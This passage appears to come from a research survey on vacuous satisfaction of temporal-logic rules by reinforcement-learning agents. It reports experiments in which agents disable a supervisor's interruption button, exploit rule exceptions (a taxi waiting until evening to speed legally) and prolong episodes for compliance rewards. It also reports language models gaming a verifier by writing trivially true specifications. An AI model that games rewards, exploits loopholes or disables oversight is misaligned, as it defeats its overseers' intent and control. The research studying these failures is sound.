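A policy that always takes the path without act scores 1, and one that always goes through act and then reset scores 0. A policy that chooses each path with probability 0.5 scores 0.5.

The score leaves out failed traces, so it is undefined for a policy that never succeeds. If a policy steps on act in half of its runs and then always skips reset, those runs fail and only the runs without act count. The policy then scores 1, the same as a policy that never steps on act, but its satisfaction probability is 0.5 and the other policy's is 1.

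A score of 1 does not show that the agent had a choice, because the goal might be out of reach from act. The environmental floor is the lowest score of any policy whose satisfaction probability is at least some chosen level η:

V_min(η) = min V(π) over all π with Pr(π ⊨ φ) ≥ η.

The difference V(π) − V_min(η) is the vacuity that the environment did not force. In FrozenLake, V_min(η) is 0 because the path over act and reset always succeeds.

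A third measure, the matched-reference excess, compares a trained policy with others that perform about equally well. Bacchiani counts policies as matched if their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most 0.02 and their task rewards by at most 5% of the range of task rewards. If M is the set of policies matched with π, not including π itself, then

excess(π) = V(π) − average of V(π′) over all π′ in M.

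A positive excess means that the policy makes the clause vacuous more often than its peers do.

### Equal success under three rewards

Bacchiani used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation, to train 50 policies with each of three rewards. The task reward does not depend on the formula. The sparse reward is given at the end of an episode if the trace satisfies the formula. The shaped reward adds intermediate rewards for moving closer to satisfaction.

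| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoid act (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The counts in the last column can be calculated from the other figures. Moves in this grid are deterministic, so a policy that always takes its best-rated action follows a single path and scores 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports a positive excess for 44 of the 50 sparse-reward policies. Given that number, only one pair of counts for the other two rewards matches all three averages. One task-reward policy violates the formula and so has no score.

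All the policies earn the same task reward and all but one satisfy the formula, so the three groups look the same on both measures. But nearly nine in ten sparse-reward policies never trigger the duty, compared with about half of the shaped-reward policies.

In the delivery example, a robot had a reason to stay idle because it sometimes dropped the parcels it carried. Here both paths always succeed, so avoiding act brings no advantage, yet 96 of the 149 satisfying policies avoided it. That total is not very informative by itself because it depends on where the squares are, and even the task reward, which ignores the formula, produced 28 policies that missed act. The differences between the rewards are more informative. Rewarding agents for satisfying the formula made them less likely to use the reset clause than training them on the task reward did, unless the formula reward was shaped.

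The sparse and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, so this difference must come from the learning process. A plausible cause is luck early in training. With the sparse reward, an agent learns only from episodes that succeed. If it reaches act, it must also find reset before the episode can succeed, so its first successes are more likely to be on paths without act, and it then repeats those paths. Bacchiani also varied the reward size, learning rate and amount of exploration, and tried a second learning algorithm, to check that the result was not due to the particular settings.

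### Triggers that every policy avoids or none can avoid

In Taxi, another standard grid, the agent must pick up a passenger and drop them off within 22 steps. Bacchiani added a clause requiring the taxi to visit a certain location after a maintenance warning. All 15 trained policies, five for each reward, completed the trip without ever triggering the warning. The policies trained on the task reward also avoided it, so there is no reason to attribute the avoidance to the formula. Bacchiani calls such cases "invariance" and advises engineers to record them as facts about the environment. The engineers would still not know whether the taxi would go for maintenance if a warning came on.

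The Water Tank task has the opposite result. A controller opens and closes a valve to keep the water level within bounds, and after each switch it must stay in the new mode for at least two more steps. For closing the valve, the clause is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (X X closed ∧ X X X closed)).

A controller that never switched would satisfy this clause vacuously. But the specification also forbids the tank to overflow or run dry from the first state onward, and the physics of the tank make it impossible to prevent both without switching. The specification therefore requires a switch even without a clause like F Q. The policies trained with the sparse and shaped rewards satisfied the specification almost every time, with a vacuity score of 0.

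In two larger grids, the choice of reward determined whether the agents learned the task. In both, the agent must visit coloured squares in order without hitting a wall. In the 9×9 grid, it must also avoid bombs after a dangerous streak of contacts, and in the 15×9 grid it must escape a moving enemy after coming close to it. The table shows how many training runs produced a policy that satisfies the specification.

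| Grid | Task reward (up to 1 million episodes) | Sparse reward (up to 2 million) | Shaped reward (up to 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15×9 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Because these specifications require every colour, an untrained agent almost never earns the sparse reward. This is the difficulty that SPECTRL's partial rewards address.

Two of DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, small test environments for unsafe behaviour, involve events outside the agent's control. In one, the agent can't prevent its supervisor's absence and must avoid punishable behaviour even then. All 50 policies trained with the sparse reward, and all 50 trained with the task reward, satisfied the formula in only half of their episodes. All 50 trained with the shaped reward satisfied it in every episode.

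In the other, a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to the goal, but the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. With the task reward, 47 of 50 policies pressed it, like the robot that disables its emergency stop. Bacchiani's specification, F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed, forbids ever pressing the button. None of the 100 policies trained with the sparse or shaped reward pressed it. They reached the goal in half of their episodes, the most possible without disabling the interruption.

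### Retraining without a clause

One way to test whether a clause influenced training is to weaken it, train again and compare the policies, but a theorem Bacchiani proves limits what this comparison can show. If a strong formula implies a weak one, any policy that satisfies the strong formula with probability 1 also satisfies the weak one with probability 1. Such a policy is optimal for both formulas, under the sparse reward and the shaped one, because no policy can do better. If the two rounds of training produce different policies, these may therefore be equally good solutions under the weak formula, and even if they produce the same policy, another run might not.

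The delivery task fits the theorem directly, though Bacchiani does not apply it to scopes. Here the strong formula is F Q ∧ G(Q → F P), the weak one is G(Q → F P), and we assume that the robot never drops a parcel.

| Policy | G(Q → F P) | F Q ∧ G(Q → F P) |
|---|---|---|
| Never pick up a parcel | 1 | 0 |
| Pick up a parcel and deliver it | 1 | 1 |

The delivering robot is optimal for both formulas, but the idle robot scores just as well under the weak one. The weak formula thus permits the robot to open the scope but does not favour doing so. Whether a learner finds the delivering robot or the idle one then depends on the kind of detail that separated the rewards in FrozenLake. With F Q added, the idle robot is no longer optimal.

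If the robot sometimes drops a parcel, as in the earlier calculation, no policy satisfies the strong formula with certainty and the theorem no longer applies. The idle robot then does better under the weak formula.

Bacchiani trained agents in FrozenLake on two objectives, neither of which implies the other, to show that a better comparison can measure training influence. One objective requires the agent to visit act and the other forbids it, and both allow the same task reward. The agents learned to satisfy their objective in all 50 runs for each. Bacchiani then compared where the two groups of policies went, using squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is near 0 when two groups behave alike. It was 0.618, far above the 0.026 that chance differences between runs would explain (p = 0.0005).

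The two objectives demand opposite behaviour, so the groups had to differ once each had learned its objective. The result confirms that the statistic can detect an effect, but does not measure the influence of the reset clause. Requiring the opening event also worked in training. All 50 sparse-reward policies visited act when the objective required it, compared with 6 of 50 under the original specification.

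Bacchiani also checked 173 published reinforcement learning specifications to see how often weakening a clause would give a usable experiment. Of these, 149 come from the DeepLTL project and 24 from work on reward machines, which are automata that define rewards. Together they contain 4,526 parts that one could weaken.

- For 3,482 parts, weakening gives the same formula as weakening some other part, so the experiment could not tell them apart. In G ¬hole, for example, weakening "hole" to false and weakening "¬hole" to true both leave G true.
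- A further problem affects 1,297 parts, some of them also in the first group. The whole formula depends on them, as F goal depends on "goal", so finding that they matter is no surprise.
- Only 631 parts, or 14%, passed the screen. In the three DeepLTL files, none passed every check.

These counts measure how often one kind of experiment would be uninformative, not how often agents satisfy specifications vacuously. The number of indispensable parts fits the pattern in SpecRLBench, where nearly all formulas require their goal events to occur.

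FrozenLake is the only one of Bacchiani's tasks in which equally successful policies used a clause to different degrees depending on the reward. Bacchiani chose the clause and could have placed the squares elsewhere. The published grids left Bacchiani fewer such choices, because their maps and rewards already existed, but several still needed a formula, which Bacchiani wrote. The environmental floor requires computing the best possible policy exactly, and all the environments are small enough for a program to do this. For a large neural network, one could still estimate the vacuity score from sampled runs, but the floor would be approximate.

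### Payment for every step without a trigger

Bacchiani's sparse reward comes once, at the end of the episode. Other methods give a reward at every step, so an agent gains more by avoiding a trigger. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, studied a technique that adds a reward after each step at which the trace so far satisfies a formula. Under a conditional rule such as G(β → φ), an agent collects this reward as long as β stays false. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more of it and got stuck in cycles.

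They explain why with a small trading game. A merchant earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item sold at the market. A rule forbids extracting wood, G(at_tree → ¬extract), and pays r points for each step that complies with it. From a square where bandits attack, the merchant can follow one of three policies:

- **Obey:** fight off the bandits, take only ore and sell it.
- **Disobey:** fight them off, take ore and wood, and sell both.
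- **Stay:** keep trying to escape without success for 15 steps, then lose 50 points.

Rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. Obeying is worth more than disobeying only if r is above 103.1, and worth more than staying only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r makes obeying the best choice. The merchant who stays never reaches the tree, so the rule never applies, and that merchant collects 15 payments for compliance while the obedient one collects 10.

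Neufeld and colleagues replace the reward for compliance with a penalty for each violation. In the trading game, a penalty above 103.1 is enough. From that square, obeying is then worth about 75 points and staying about −10, because the merchant no longer gets a reward for avoiding the tree. As in Osei's cleaning room, the penalty gives no incentive to start work. The merchant leaves the bandits only because the ore is worth money.

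### Waiting for an exception

An agent may also be able to time its actions so that a rule doesn't apply. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call it "norm avoidance" when an agent follows the letter of a rule but uses a loophole to defeat its purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives an example from training. A simulated taxi must not speed unless it is late, meaning that it has a passenger on board in the evening. It loses half a point for each fast move and a full point for each slow one. In one version of the task, it loses no points for time spent before it has a passenger. The trained agent waited until evening to drive its passenger at high speed, and earned the highest possible reward without any violations.

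The taxi cannot make the evening come sooner, but it can delay its work until then, so an event being outside the agent's control does not rule out avoidance. If a bell rings at a fixed time and a duty applies from then on, the robot might finish all its tasks before the bell.

Alcaraz proposes that the agent learn both its expected reward and how likely each action is to lead to a state where an exception switches the rule off. The agent counts as responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. It chooses the actions with the fewest expected violations and, among those, the ones that least exploit exceptions for which it is responsible. It breaks any remaining ties by choosing the highest reward. Two extended versions also take into account which goals the agent can reach.

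Alcaraz compared these methods on six small cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule, so it waits at a stop to collect more passengers, falls behind schedule and then speeds. The policy with the highest reward behaved correctly in one of the six cases, the basic method in four, one extended version in five and the other in all six. Alcaraz designed the cases and the methods and decided which behaviour was correct, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the method would work on other tasks.

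The cases also contain no chance events, so a weakness of strict priorities doesn't arise in them. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of collision, so under strict priorities the car stays in the garage, however small the risk and however useful the trip. A method that stops an agent from exploiting exceptions could, in the same way, keep it from ever starting its task.

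### A deadline that never arrives

Neufeld and colleagues use penalties of different sizes instead of a strict order, and search for sizes that give a good balance. They trained neural networks to play Pac-Man, a larger setting than the grids above. The player earns 10 points for each food pellet and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. One set of rules contains a conflict:

- The player must never eat a ghost.
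- It must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.

The second rule has higher priority, but a player can satisfy both by never reaching 100 points. The duty resembles a "before R" scope with an optional closing event. These are the averages for two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN.

| Algorithm | Games that missed the deadline | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
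| DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |

The PPO players usually ate one ghost, as the higher-priority rule requires. The DQN players ate a ghost in at most 9% of games and missed the deadline in 41%. In the other half of their games they did neither, which is possible only if the score never reached 100. Players trained without any rules win about 84% of games and average nearly 1,500 points, so a game does not normally end with a score below 100.

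The averages don't show why the scores stayed so low. The DQN players may have learned to hold back, or they may have played badly and lost early. Neufeld and colleagues treat the result as a sign that DQN has trouble with conflicting rules. Separating the two explanations would require counting the games in which a surviving player left pellets uneaten. Either way, a game that ends below 100 points counts as a success in the violation count for the second rule.

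### Language models that write empty specifications

A related problem occurs when a language model learns to write specifications for computer programs. *Re:Form* (2025) rewards a model when a verifier confirms that the program meets the specification the model has written. The paper reports that the model exploited this reward by writing weak specifications that hold trivially. To address this, it adds a reward that depends on how specifications imply one another.

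*SpecRL* (2026) deals with the same problem by giving no reward for certain empty specifications, such as "requires false". A "requires" line states what must be true when the program starts for the rest of the specification to apply. Since "false" is never true, the specification never applies, and the verifier accepts it whatever the program does. If such specifications were rewarded, they could score higher than meaningful ones that fail verification, just as the idle robot outscored the one that sometimes dropped a parcel. These models write the specification themselves, so they can create a scope that nothing could open, while a robot can only keep a scope closed through its actions.
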